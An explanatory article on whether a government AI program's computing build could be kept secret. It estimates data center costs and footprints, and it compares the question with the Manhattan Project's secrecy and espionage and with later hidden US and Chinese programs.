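# Secret government AI projects: whether a large computing build can be kept hidden

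## What a secret computing program has to hide, and from whom

A secret government AI project is a program in which a state develops or runs advanced artificial intelligence, usually for its armed forces or intelligence services, and keeps some part of the work from outsiders. Governments have hidden aircraft, codebreaking and nuclear weapons programs before. Advanced AI is hard to hide because the most capable systems need so much hardware. Someone has to buy tens of thousands of specialized chips, construct buildings to hold them, supply as much electricity as a town uses, and hire people who can make it all work. Each step leaves traces, such as an order at a chip company, a building permit or a new power line. Whether a government could still keep the program secret depends a good deal on what "secret" means and who is looking.

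### Chips, weights and compartments

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google designs its own, called TPUs. AI data centers house these chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of such sites, defines an AI data center as a building or group of neighboring buildings with a shared owner or operator, running hardware specialized for AI.

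Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100. The newer Nvidia B300 counts as about two and a half H100-equivalents. Analysts also commonly measure size by electrical power in megawatts (MW). As a rule of thumb, 10,000 H100-equivalents draw roughly 10 MW.

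To train an AI model, thousands of chips work through a vast body of text, images or practice problems for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers a little at a time until the model performs well. These numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without repeating the training. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, built much of the security argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* on this fact. In the short run, he worried even more about "algorithmic secrets", the technical methods behind a better model. He estimated that stealing them would help a rival as much as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger, and that the essentials of many of them fit into a short conversation.

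US agencies classify secret information as confidential, secret or top secret, depending on how much its release could damage national security. To read a document, a person needs both a clearance at the right level and a need for it in their work. Compartments enforce the second requirement by restricting a body of information to the people whose tasks require it, so the engineer who sizes the cooling system may never learn what the chips compute. People work with the most closely held intelligence in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building accredited for that purpose. Aschenbrenner thought compartments could work for AI because perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need the details of a given breakthrough, though thousands across the labs had access to the most important secrets when he wrote.

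### Existence, purpose and content

A government can try to hide a program's existence, its purpose or its content. If the existence is secret, outsiders do not know that the program or building exists. If the purpose is secret, they can see the building or the spending but do not know what it is for, or they believe a false account of it. Weapons laboratories more often keep the content secret. Everyone knows the program and its aim, but the designs, methods, data and results stay inside.

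The program's existence is the hardest of these to hide, because the program has to suppress or explain away every trace at once and keep doing so for years. Hiding the content of its work is a narrower task that requires controlling the people and networks inside a fence, and the fence itself can be conspicuous.

Ordinary commercial discretion can be enough to keep a data center's purpose unclear. Epoch AI can photograph Google's site in Omaha but still lists Google DeepMind only as a "speculative" user. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* changed the recorded owner of the chips at one Chinese site from the data center company VNET to ByteDance, and marked the new owner as speculative too. This is a fairly weak form of secrecy, because outsiders already knew that both sites were AI data centers and were unsure only who used the site or owned the chips. A government that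 wanted people to mistake an AI site for something else would need a cover story, a false but believable public explanation.

The LessWrong forum thread *What would be the signs of AI Manhattan Projects starting* has examples of both approaches. One commenter speculated that a government could hide an AI program inside a large public one, such as a moon base, which would need robotics and AI experts anyway. The same commenter also gave a real example, Plant 42, an aerospace site in California that has built secret aircraft for decades. It has no cover story, since people know that secret work goes on there, and it hides only what that work is.

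### Who is looking

Journalists and the public work from permits, budget documents, commercial satellite images and conversations with people who live or work near a site. Epoch AI first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times.

Commercial rivals see different signs of a secret program. They compete for the same chips, generators and engineers, so a very large order from an unnamed buyer may delay theirs. They also hire one another's staff. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, who interviewed more than 100 specialists for a report on a possible national project, called the Silicon Valley gossip mill "a surprisingly reliable source" on what the leading labs would do next. Rivals mostly want to know the content of the work, above all its methods.

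Foreign intelligence services can use everything the other two groups use, plus their own satellites, hackers and recruited insiders. They also have no reason to publish what they find. If a newspaper reports a hidden site, the people running the program at least learn that the secret is out, whereas a spy agency stays quiet and keeps collecting.

A program can be hidden from one audience and not from another. The American atomic program of the 1940s stayed hidden from most of the public while Soviet spies reported from inside it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) alleges that the Chinese government may similarly know more at times about OpenAI's most advanced work than the US government does, because Chinese agencies spy on American companies and American agencies do not. The paper also says that all the leading US labs are "almost certainly" penetrated. That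 judgment rests largely on interviews, many of them anonymous, and the paper argues for much tighter security, so the claim is better read as an informed allegation than as a measurement.

A program can also keep its model weights secret but fail to hide how much computing power it has. Anyone with a satellite picture of a data center can count the cooling units and estimate its computing power, though they can't learn anything about the weights that way.

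### What a billion dollars buys

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry puts the Nebraska site at about $9.0 billion, with 237 MW of power for computing equipment (IT power) and 199,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, $1 billion buys about 26 MW of IT power and 22,000 H100-equivalents.

That average combines very different rates, because the site mixes four types of Google chip. The first building, which opened in April 2024, cost an estimated $3.0 billion and holds 40,000 H100-equivalents, or about 13,000 per billion dollars. The third opened around the end of June 2026, cost the same, and added 111,000, or 37,000 per billion. Someone planning a secret program now would get roughly the newer rate.

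Results are similar for two recent sites with Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* entry covers a Texas campus with B200 and B300 chips, and its *Meta Aiken* entry covers a South Carolina site that uses only B300s. The table also includes Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Chinese chips.

| Site | Cost | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per $1 billion |
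|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Omaha, whole site | $9.0 billion | 237 MW | 199,000 | 22,000 |
| Google Omaha, third building | $3.0 billion | 79 MW | 111,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | $31.2 billion | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 33,000 |
| Meta Aiken | $4.9 billion | 129 MW | 147,000 | 30,000 |
| Huawei Horinger | $6.4 billion | 170 MW | 81,000 | 13,000 |

Every row works out at about 26 MW per billion dollars because Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes the same cost for every site, $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, whatever chips it holds. Of that, $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for buildings, land and utility works. Real costs vary with the chips, the deal the buyer negotiated and the local labor market. The power figures are estimates too, and Epoch expects about 80% of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

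In late 2026, a billion dollars should buy about 30,000 H100-equivalents, or about 12,000 physical B300 chips. This estimate assumes current Nvidia or Google hardware, Epoch's cost ratio and no extra spending on secrecy. The last assumption is surely too optimistic, since vetted builders and guards cost money. Including cooling and other overheads, the site would need 32 to 37 MW of power. That would supply more than 30,000 American homes, at Epoch's rate of roughly a million homes per gigawatt.

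A state that had to rely on Huawei's chips would have more to hide. Horinger needs about two and a half times as much power as Abilene for the same amount of computing, so it also needs more cooling and a bigger substation.

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, assume that a training run lasts 100 days and that the chips deliver 40% of their peak speed at 8-bit precision. On those assumptions, the billion-dollar site's 30,000 H100-equivalents would perform about 2 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That is ten times what Berg and Ho give for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and half their figure for Grok 3, the largest training run they knew of in July 2025. The site would be substantial but far from today's frontier. Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis that tops Epoch's list, has about fifty times as much computing power. A government might get more out of the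 smaller site by running a model that a company had already trained elsewhere. It would then mainly need to hide how officials use the model.

### What the site needs

The program first needs land and time to build. At Abilene, land clearing began at the end of May 2024 and the first building was fully operational in late September 2025, according to Epoch AI. The site was visible from above for those sixteen months, and free satellite images, though blurry, can show cleared ground and new roofs.

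The site also needs power, which requires a nearby substation, the yard of transformers that connects it to the grid, and a utility has to plan for it. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, so there are usually chillers or cooling towers around the building or on its roof. Data centers also keep rows of diesel generators in case the grid fails. In the United States, the generators normally require an air quality permit, and the application may state their number and capacity. The application for Abilene's first two buildings includes blueprints. A 26 MW site would still be far less conspicuous than Abilene, and Epoch acknowledges that it probably misses many sites below 100 MW.

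People are harder to do without. Construction crews come and go for a year or more, and even parked cars can be evidence. Epoch took the sparse parking beside two of Abilene's buildings as a hint that they were not yet fully running. The permanent staff is much smaller, and Meta promised 100 operating jobs at Aiken. A program that trains its own models also needs researchers, who have colleagues, publication records and public profiles. Commenters on the LessWrong thread expected researchers' sudden disappearance from public view to be an early sign of a secret program.

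Suppliers also know a good deal. Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, told investors on an earnings call in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW. A government could forbid such announcements by contract, but the supply chain would be harder to hide. Harris and Harris point out that American data centers rely on Chinese manufacturers for key components and largely on Taiwan for making and packaging the chips. Some suppliers are therefore within easy reach of Chinese intelligence, the service the program most wants to avoid.

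Published budgets can be a poor guide to what a site costs. In 2024 Meta announced an investment of more than $800 million in its Aiken site, which Epoch now estimates at $4.9 billion, about six times as much. The gap need not involve deceit, since Meta's figure was a minimum and may have left out the servers.

### Why people began to ask

The idea of a national AI project moved from Silicon Valley conversation into policy debate in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of mental work. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location, the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power.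 Nobody could hide the existence of a program like that, but he wanted to keep its content secret.

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress*. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, and all twelve commissioners voted to approve the report. They asked for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and for a "DX" rating, the top grade in the system that gives defense orders priority at suppliers. This too would have been a public act, and other customers of the same suppliers would presumably have noticed its effects.

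The comparison, taken literally, implies a project far bigger than the billion-dollar site. Berg and Ho estimated that the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of US economic output in its peak year, equivalent to about $122 billion today, and that the Apollo program took twice that share in its own peak year. They calculated that if the country pooled its AI chips and spent near the Apollo level for three years, it could assemble the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips, drawing 7.4 gigawatts. They left open how secret such a project would be.

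The government then openly launched a national AI effort. President Trump signed the order on November 24, 2025, the Department of Energy announced it in a press release the same day, and the Federal Register published the full text as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and directs the department to join its supercomputers, secure cloud systems and federal scientific data into one platform for training scientific models and running AI agents. It also requires vetting of users and compliance with classification rules. The mission's existence and general purpose are therefore public, but some of its content could remain secret. The published order also would not prevent an agency from running a hidden program on part of the same hardware, much as the LessWrong commenter imagined with the moon base,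 though nothing in the order suggests that such a program exists.

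## The Manhattan Project: hidden from the public, open to Soviet spies

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, is the usual example of a large program that a government kept secret. It was far larger than the billion-dollar computing site described above. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts its cost through 1945 at $1.89 billion, or about $30 billion in 2012 prices. Most of the money went into factories. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which separated the rare uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, took 63% of it, and the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state took 21%. The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, which designed the bombs, took 4%. Besides these three main sites, the project had four heavy-water plants and research groups at universities from Columbia to Berkeley.

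Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, but many more people knew something about the project because workers kept leaving and being replaced. Construction crews at Hanford turned over at about 20% a month. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), Wellerstein estimates that half a million people, about one American in 250, worked on the bomb before the war ended. They all knew where they had worked, even though most never learned what they were making.

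### How the Army hid it

Project leaders wanted to keep the bomb project from Congress from the start. At the end of 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, told President Roosevelt that building a bomb would cost $400 million. He warned that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". Bush also feared that any committee would see the bomb as science fiction, according to Wellerstein's *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011). So the Army at first paid for the project with money that Congress had already approved for its engineers. The spending was easier to hide because the bomb cost less than 1% of the roughly $300 billion the country spent on the war.

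By early 1944 the project needed more money than that source could provide. Its leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, according to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history by the National Counterintelligence Center. Roosevelt told them to brief the leaders of both parties, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson and Bush spoke to three House leaders in February and four senators in June. All seven promised to get the money approved without public discussion of its purpose, and Congress approved $800 million under the heading "expediting production". Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter who traced the money, read the floor debates and found that nobody had asked about it. She told the interviewer in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that she would not have noticed the phrase either.

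More members of Congress gradually learned of the project. Representative Albert Engel of Michigan, who toured military sites at his own expense to look for waste, realized that something was going on at Oak Ridge because the Army would not let him in. In 1945 the "expediting production" money also ran short, and Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson (1945) had to ask a House subcommittee, in closed session, for permission to move other Army funds into it. That May, Engel and four colleagues finally spent two days at Oak Ridge and came back supporting the project. Harry Truman, then a senator, tried for years to audit the project, worked out roughly what it was for and, as Wellerstein recounts, told a constituent.

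The project's name was a simpler disguise. The Army Corps of Engineers names its districts after places, and the first headquarters was on Broadway in New York, so the project became the Manhattan Engineer District. The name stayed after headquarters moved to Oak Ridge in August 1943, so it now suggested the wrong part of the country. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, preferred it to an earlier code name, "Development of Substitute Materials", because it was duller.

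Inside the sites, Groves compartmentalized information. He wanted each person to know everything he needed for his job "and nothing else". The Army applied this rule to factories as well as laboratories. It divided up plant blueprints, had equipment made in one place and assembled in another, and spread orders for raw materials over several suppliers. Workers at one uranium plant received a plausible but false account of what it produced.

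Many scientists hated this compartmentalization. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that it had delayed a key insight about uranium-235 by eighteen months, and his colleague Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, partly because of the security rules. But Groves believed that people worked faster when they kept to their own task, and there was no way to test who was right. His system did have exceptions, such as the weekly scientific colloquium that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, insisted on holding there, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy*.

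Officials built Los Alamos because they thought secret work would leak too easily from universities, as Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data*. Its staff lived behind a fence, and censors read their mail. Remoteness helped less at Hanford, where the Army had to evict many landowners, some of whom went to court. Du Pont, the contractor, then needed housing for thousands of workers in towns that already resented the project. Local papers criticized it and rumors spread, so Army officers gave talks at service clubs to calm people down.

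In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters across the country not to mention atomic energy, uranium or a list of related subjects. Groves had hesitated, fearing that such a notice would do more harm than good, and newsrooms could indeed infer from it which subject mattered. Compliance was voluntary, with no fines, but Army staff checked some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. They tried to keep Los Alamos out of the press completely. Near Oak Ridge and Hanford they let local papers print social notes and land disputes, because complete silence about such big sites would have attracted more attention. The Army gave up on hiding the existence of those two sites from their neighbors and hid only their purpose.

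### What got out

Stories got past the press code fairly often. In late 1943, a Washington Post columnist wrote that a Senate committee was about to investigate a "half-a-billion dollar" War Department project in Washington state. At almost the same time, several Tennessee papers quoted the head of the state's draft service on a secret weapon at Oak Ridge that might end the war. Censors got both stories withdrawn, but some readers had already seen them.

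Wellerstein (2013) calls a column in the Cleveland Press on March 13, 1944, the worst of the Manhattan Project leaks. Jack Raper, a columnist back from a vacation in New Mexico, described a "forbidden city" called Los Alamos with 5,000 to 6,000 residents. He named Oppenheimer as its chief, passed on local talk of huge explosions, and reported that no mechanic there was allowed to finish a piece of work. His guesses about the city's purpose, including a beam that would stop the engines of German planes, were wrong. But a spy who looked up Oppenheimer would have learned that he was a theoretical physicist, and could have drawn conclusions from that.

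The head of security at Los Alamos did not think his staff could have prevented the story, though the post's commander called the newspaper irresponsible. Thousands of local construction workers had been on the site, its staff shopped in Santa Fe, and people in the town had long known that some scientific project was under way. Groves stopped a follow-up in Time magazine and considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties. In his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information*, Groves considered a radio program about atomic explosions potentially more damaging. As far as he could find out, none of these lapses had interested a foreign power. Wellerstein attributes much of that to luck.

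The Army counted its security cases in the *Manhattan District History*, a classified multivolume work that Groves commissioned in 1944. The Energy Department released the volume on security in 2014, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported its figures in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. Investigators handled more than 1,500 cases of information reaching unauthorized people, about 100 suspected espionage cases and about 200 suspected sabotage cases. The leak count starts in September 1943, so if it runs to the end of 1945, investigators opened an average of more than 50 leak cases a month.

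These figures count suspected cases, and most of the leaks came from carelessness. Investigators looked into Protestant ministers in the South who were preaching about the energy in uranium-235, and traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014) overstated the figures as 200 acts of sabotage and 100 "confirmed" cases of espionage. The National Counterintelligence Center knows of no definite sabotage by enemy agents. In one suspicious case, someone had driven nails through the covering of electric cables at Oak Ridge, but the evidence pointed to disgruntled employees.

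### The missing papers

One of the most revealing clues was that most American scientists stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. After the discovery of fission in Berlin, researchers everywhere had published on it. In 1939 refugee physicists in the United States began urging their colleagues to hold such papers back, and in April 1940 the National Research Council set up a committee that persuaded most American scientists to do so. This kept new results from German readers, but anyone who followed the field could see that the papers had stopped.

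In 1940 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. He would have expected British and American physicists to take up the result, but he noticed that they had almost stopped publishing papers on fission. He inferred that they were working in secret on a bomb, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to warn him. The people on LessWrong who expected AI researchers to drop out of public view at the start of a secret program had the same kind of inference in mind.

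Flyorov could not tell from the journals where the work was being done, what method it used, or how far along it was. Soviet intelligence also already knew what he had to report. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, an Energy Department history, dates Moscow's first word of Anglo-American interest in a bomb to September 1941, probably from John Cairncross, a British official's private secretary. German physicists had access to the same journals and also heard rumors of a bomb project, but they never did more than suspect there was one.

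### The spies

Counterintelligence officers did catch some Soviet sources. In early 1943 they learned that employees of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley were passing information through Communist Party members to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed them, and the Army drafted those it could and watched them. In 1944 the FBI found that a Soviet agent had also recruited staff at the project's Chicago laboratory.

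These successes left officials too confident. The *Manhattan District History* said that quick action had kept spies from passing on any substantial information (Aftergood 2014, *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*). Security officers at Los Alamos read the mail and listened to telephone calls, but they caught no spies there (Wellerstein 2015, *Why spy?*).

Klaus Fuchs was the most important spy they missed. A physicist and German communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis, he offered his services to Soviet intelligence in late 1941, while working on the British bomb program. He came to the United States with a team of British scientists and joined the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, where he worked on implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, he gave sketches of the Nagasaki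 bomb's design to Harry Gold, a courier for Soviet intelligence. He spied for political reasons, and later said that he had divided his mind into two compartments, one for his friends and one for his spying. After the war, American codebreakers in the Venona operation identified him from intercepted Soviet cables, and he confessed in January 1950.

Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, was 19 when he approached Soviet intelligence in the fall of 1944. He had no link to Fuchs. His information on implosion was less detailed than Fuchs's, but it let Moscow check one source against the other. In old age, Hall said he had wanted to keep a balance of power. Wellerstein suspects that this was an older man's rationalization, and that perhaps a good deal of teenage ego was involved. But notes that a former KGB officer copied from the agency's archive record Hall giving his Soviet contact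 a similar reason at the time, that the Soviet Union should not face blackmail at a peace conference. The FBI learned about Hall in the early 1950s, but he admitted nothing, and prosecutors could not use the Venona cables without revealing them. The public did not find out until the mid-1990s.

David Greenglass was an Army machinist who worked on implosion parts and knew only what passed through the workshop. Through his wife, he sent what he knew to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, who ran a ring of communist engineers in New York. "I was young, stupid, and immature, but I was a good Communist," Greenglass said later. Fuchs's confession led the FBI to Gold, and Gold led it to Greenglass, who testified against the Rosenbergs. At their trial he gave the first public description of an implosion bomb, according to *The riddle of Julius Rosenberg* (Wellerstein, 2014).

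George Koval, unlike the others, was a professional spy. Born in Iowa, he moved to the Soviet Union with his family in 1932, and Soviet military intelligence trained him and sent him back to the United States in 1940. The US Army then drafted him, noticed his technical ability and assigned him to radiation safety, first at Oak Ridge and later at a plant in Dayton, Ohio, that produced polonium for the bomb's trigger. The job gave him reason to go almost anywhere in the plants, and he reported on what they made and how. He returned to the Soviet Union in 1948, before anyone exposed him. Few people in the West had heard of him until 2007, when President Putin gave him a posthumous award and the Kremlin credited him with speeding up the Soviet bomb.

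Historians are still identifying Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project. In 2019 they confirmed a fourth at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, an Army electrical engineer who had worked on the bomb's firing circuits. The FBI had found out about him in 1955, after he had left for the Soviet Union. Carr and McGehee (2021), in *The fourth atomic spy*, judge that Fuchs knew far more than Seborer did. Other spies are still known only by code names. In the summer of 1944 a stranger walked into the Soviet consulate in New York, left a package of secret papers about the project and disappeared. Soviet intelligence tried to identify the stranger, hoping to recruit them, but never succeeded.

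### Why the screening failed

Officials knew about the risk in some of these cases and accepted it. The clearest example is Oppenheimer, who was not a spy. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer reported that he might still be connected with the Communist Party. The officer listed replacing him as one option but recommended a stern warning, and in July Groves had Oppenheimer cleared as "absolutely essential to the project". Few people could do such work, and Groves later wrote that speed came before everything else.

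Fuchs passed security vetting on similar reasoning. Britain's security service, MI5, knew of his communist past but decided that his scientific value outweighed a risk it considered slight. In *An Interview with Nancy Thorndike Greenspan*, his biographer told the Washington Independent Review of Books that MI5 also wanted to keep his background from the Americans. The Americans relied on British assurances and did no checks of their own.

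Taking on most of the Los Alamos spies did not look like a hard decision. Three of the four were very young soldiers (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2020), and the project was short of technicians. Compartmentalization gave little protection against Fuchs, because he needed to know the bomb's design to do his job.

A wartime agreement also split counterintelligence between the FBI, the Army and the Navy, and the FBI and the Army did not get on. Groves told Congress after the war that his security force had focused mainly on leaks and indiscretions, and less on finding disloyal people. Although The New York Times described officials as blind to Soviet spying, the dismissals at Berkeley show that they knew about it by 1943 but misjudged how much of it they had stopped.

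Better vetting might have caught Fuchs, but it probably could not have kept Soviet intelligence out of the project. Hundreds of Americans were giving Moscow secrets of various kinds. Most of the atomic spies volunteered, and they acted without knowing about each other. OSTI considers it "highly unlikely" that anyone could have prevented the penetration.

### The Smyth Report and the Soviet bomb

On August 12, 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the government published a technical account of the project, known as the Smyth Report after its author, the physicist Henry Smyth. The short history *The Manhattan Project* describes the report's aim as satisfying public curiosity without giving away atomic secrets.

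Once the project's existence and purpose were public, tens of thousands of former employees could talk to reporters. Groves allowed the Smyth Report because he feared they would let details out piecemeal, with nobody choosing what to omit. A single official report showed everyone what they could and couldn't discuss. Some officials also thought that citizens of a democracy ought to know about such a weapon, and that the Soviet Union would easily learn most of the contents anyway. Smyth wrote mainly about physics, which was the least secret part. He left out most of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering, which Wellerstein considers the hard part.

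The historian Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), thinks Groves's critics had the stronger argument. Groves guarded the most advanced technical details, but a country starting late could save a lot of time just by knowing the general outline. Soviet engineers used the Smyth Report as a checklist of the problems in separating uranium and as a textbook for thousands of new recruits. Soviet spies supplied some of the details it left out.

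The first Soviet bomb, tested on August 29, 1949, was nearly identical in design to the one the Americans had tested in New Mexico four years earlier. It is less clear how much time espionage saved. OSTI says at least 12 to 18 months. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, which implies a gain of about two or three years. Gordin is more skeptical, because Soviet scientists distrusted the material and checked it so laboriously that it may have reduced their uncertainty without saving them time. Wellerstein also doubts that anyone can quantify the gain, and notes that most of the work lay in producing the uranium and plutonium. A saving of one to three years seems the most reasonable estimate, since checking a design that works is usually easier than finding one, but the Soviet Union still had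 to build its own plutonium plants.

### How far the comparison holds

The Army had advantages that a government today would lack. Editors accepted censorship because the country was at war, and a censor could stop a story by calling a few wire services. There were also no satellites, so Raper could only guess at the area of Los Alamos, "from eight to 20 square miles". Anyone can now look at such a site from above. The secret had to last only about three years, until the bomb made it public, while a computing program might have to stay hidden for as long as it runs.

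Congress may still be able to keep such a secret. Staff and members told Edmondson that it would not hold today because somebody would rush to tell the press. She was less sure, because only a few senior legislators would hear of it and, in her experience, they tend to keep quiet.

The Manhattan Project was easier to hide because nobody else wanted a uranium separation plant in 1943. No rival customer could notice that the government had taken all the equipment, and no investor was asking the manufacturers about their orders. But the lack of a commercial market also made the Oak Ridge site harder to disguise, because it looked like nothing else in Tennessee. A secret data center could blend in with hundreds of ordinary ones, although its builders would have to buy chips in a market that many people watch.

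A billion-dollar computing site would cost less than a thirtieth as much as the Manhattan Project in real terms and would need far fewer people to build and run. That should mean less gossip in town and fewer former workers who know where the site is. A smaller workforce would help less against a spy like Fuchs, since one person in the right job was enough to pass secrets to the Soviets.

A stolen AI model could also be put to use sooner than stolen bomb designs. After receiving Fuchs's sketches, the Soviet Union still had to mine uranium and build reactors before it had a bomb. A model's weights are the finished product and need only chips to run. Stolen training methods are closer to what Fuchs passed on, and are most useful to a rival that already has a large computing site.

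## Later hidden programs: spy planes, a ship, a headquarters, supercomputers and a chip laboratory

After 1945 the United States kept hiding expensive hardware, and China has since done the same. None of the later programs was nearly as large as the Manhattan Project, but several cost about as much as the billion-dollar computing site, and some hid computers. In the table below, "time hidden" runs from the start of work until the secret came out. In some cases, only the program's purpose was secret. Costs are in the prices of the time, and many are rough.

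| Program | Cost | People | Cover | Time hidden | Who found out first, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 spy plane | $19 million for 20 aircraft | Small design team, plus CIA and Air Force staff | Weather research | 20 months from the Soviet Union, over 5 years from the public | Soviet radar crews, on the early flights |
| CORONA spy satellites | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Staff at several contractors | Scientific satellites | 37 years, officially | Soviet officials and reporters guessed early; the US confirmed it in 1995 |
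| Glomar Explorer salvage ship | About $350 million | Crew of about 170, plus contractors | Seabed mining | About 5 years | Reporters, after a burglary |
| F-117 attack aircraft | About $6.6 billion | Thousands | Older jets at the same base | About 10 years, officially | The press, years before the Air Force confirmed it |
| Spy satellite headquarters, Virginia | $310 to $347 million | About 3,000 office staff | A contractor's office complex | About 4 years | Senate audit staff |
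| NSA computers at Oak Ridge | $41 million for the building | About 300 | A bland name, next to an open laboratory | About 8 years | A journalist, from former officials |
| NSA data center, Utah | About $2 billion | 100 to 200 permanent staff | A vague official purpose | Existence never secret | The agency announced it |
| China's first two exascale supercomputers | Several billion dollars | Often over 1,000 per machine | None, only silence | About 7 months after testing | A trade journalist, from a contact in China |
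| Shenzhen chip-making machine | Unknown | Thousands in the wider effort | False names and go-between buyers | Up to 6 years | Journalists, from insiders |
| Military complex near Beijing | Unknown | Unknown | No stated purpose | Months | US intelligence and journalists, from satellite images |

In today's money, the Glomar Explorer cost more than $2 billion and the Virginia headquarters about $750 million, making them the closest in cost to the computing site. Only the Beijing complex was discovered mainly through satellite images. Most of the others were exposed through people or paperwork.

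### Spy planes and a satellite disguised as science

In November 1954, President Eisenhower approved the U-2, a plane that could photograph the Soviet Union from about 70,000 feet. A classified CIA history (1992) describes how the agency hid the spending. It paid for the project from a reserve fund for covert work, which its director could spend without the usual vouchers. Richard Bissell, who ran the project, mailed a check to the home of Kelly Johnson, Lockheed's designer. The Air Force supplied engines from its existing orders because a separate contract might have attracted attention. Lockheed delivered 20 aircraft for $18,977,597, including its profit, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents.

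Suppliers noticed odd orders anyway. Johnson asked an instrument company for altimeters that read up to 80,000 feet. The company's altimeters went only to 45,000, so CIA security staff had to invent a story about experimental rocket planes. Shell developed a special fuel for the U-2 that used the same petroleum byproducts as Flit, its bug spray. To make enough of the fuel in 1955, Shell cut production of Flit, which caused a national shortage. Nobody seems to have connected the shortage with a spy plane. But a secret buyer who takes a large share of an ordinary product leaves less for other buyers, and buyers of AI chips would be much quicker to ask why.

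In one case the CIA protected secret work by adding no security. James Baker, a Harvard astronomer, was designing the U-2's lenses while also designing unclassified ones for the Smithsonian Institution. A CIA official told him to do the secret work in the open and leave his papers unclassified, because special precautions would make people curious. The agency judged this a great success.

The plane itself needed a better explanation because it looked strange on a runway. The CIA arranged for the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a civilian research agency, to announce that U-2s were studying high-altitude weather. This was an unlucky choice because the Air Force had also claimed to be doing weather research in early 1956, when it sent 516 camera balloons toward the Soviet bloc and China. Soviet officials collected many of the balloons and displayed them in Moscow.

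CIA leaders hoped that Soviet radar would miss the U-2, or catch only glimpses of it. A study by CIA analysts concluded in May 1956 that the agency should assume the plane would be detected, but it had little effect. Soviet radar picked up the first flights over the Soviet Union that July, and fighters tried to intercept them. So the Soviet government, which the CIA most wanted to deceive, knew about the flights almost at once, while most of Congress and the American public did not. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, had briefed only four legislators, fewer than the seven who were told about the atomic bomb in 1944.

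The public found out in May 1960, when a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers. Two of Eisenhower's science advisers had suggested in 1956 that the government should admit the flights if it ever lost a plane. Bissell's staff still planned to tell the weather story, even if a pilot was captured. After the United States told that story, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he had Powers alive, and the false explanation became more embarrassing than the lost plane.

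Nobody can hide a rocket launch, so the CORONA satellites that took over from the U-2 also depended on a cover story. The Air Force called the early ones Discoverer, described them as scientific and engineering tests, and in 1959 put mice aboard one. Blank writes in *Secret History* that CORONA flew 145 missions between 1960 and 1972 and that Kodak developed the film in a secret laboratory. The Soviet Union had its own photographic satellites from 1962 and would have understood what the American ones were for. The secrecy mostly protected how well the cameras worked, and the government did not release the pictures until 1995.

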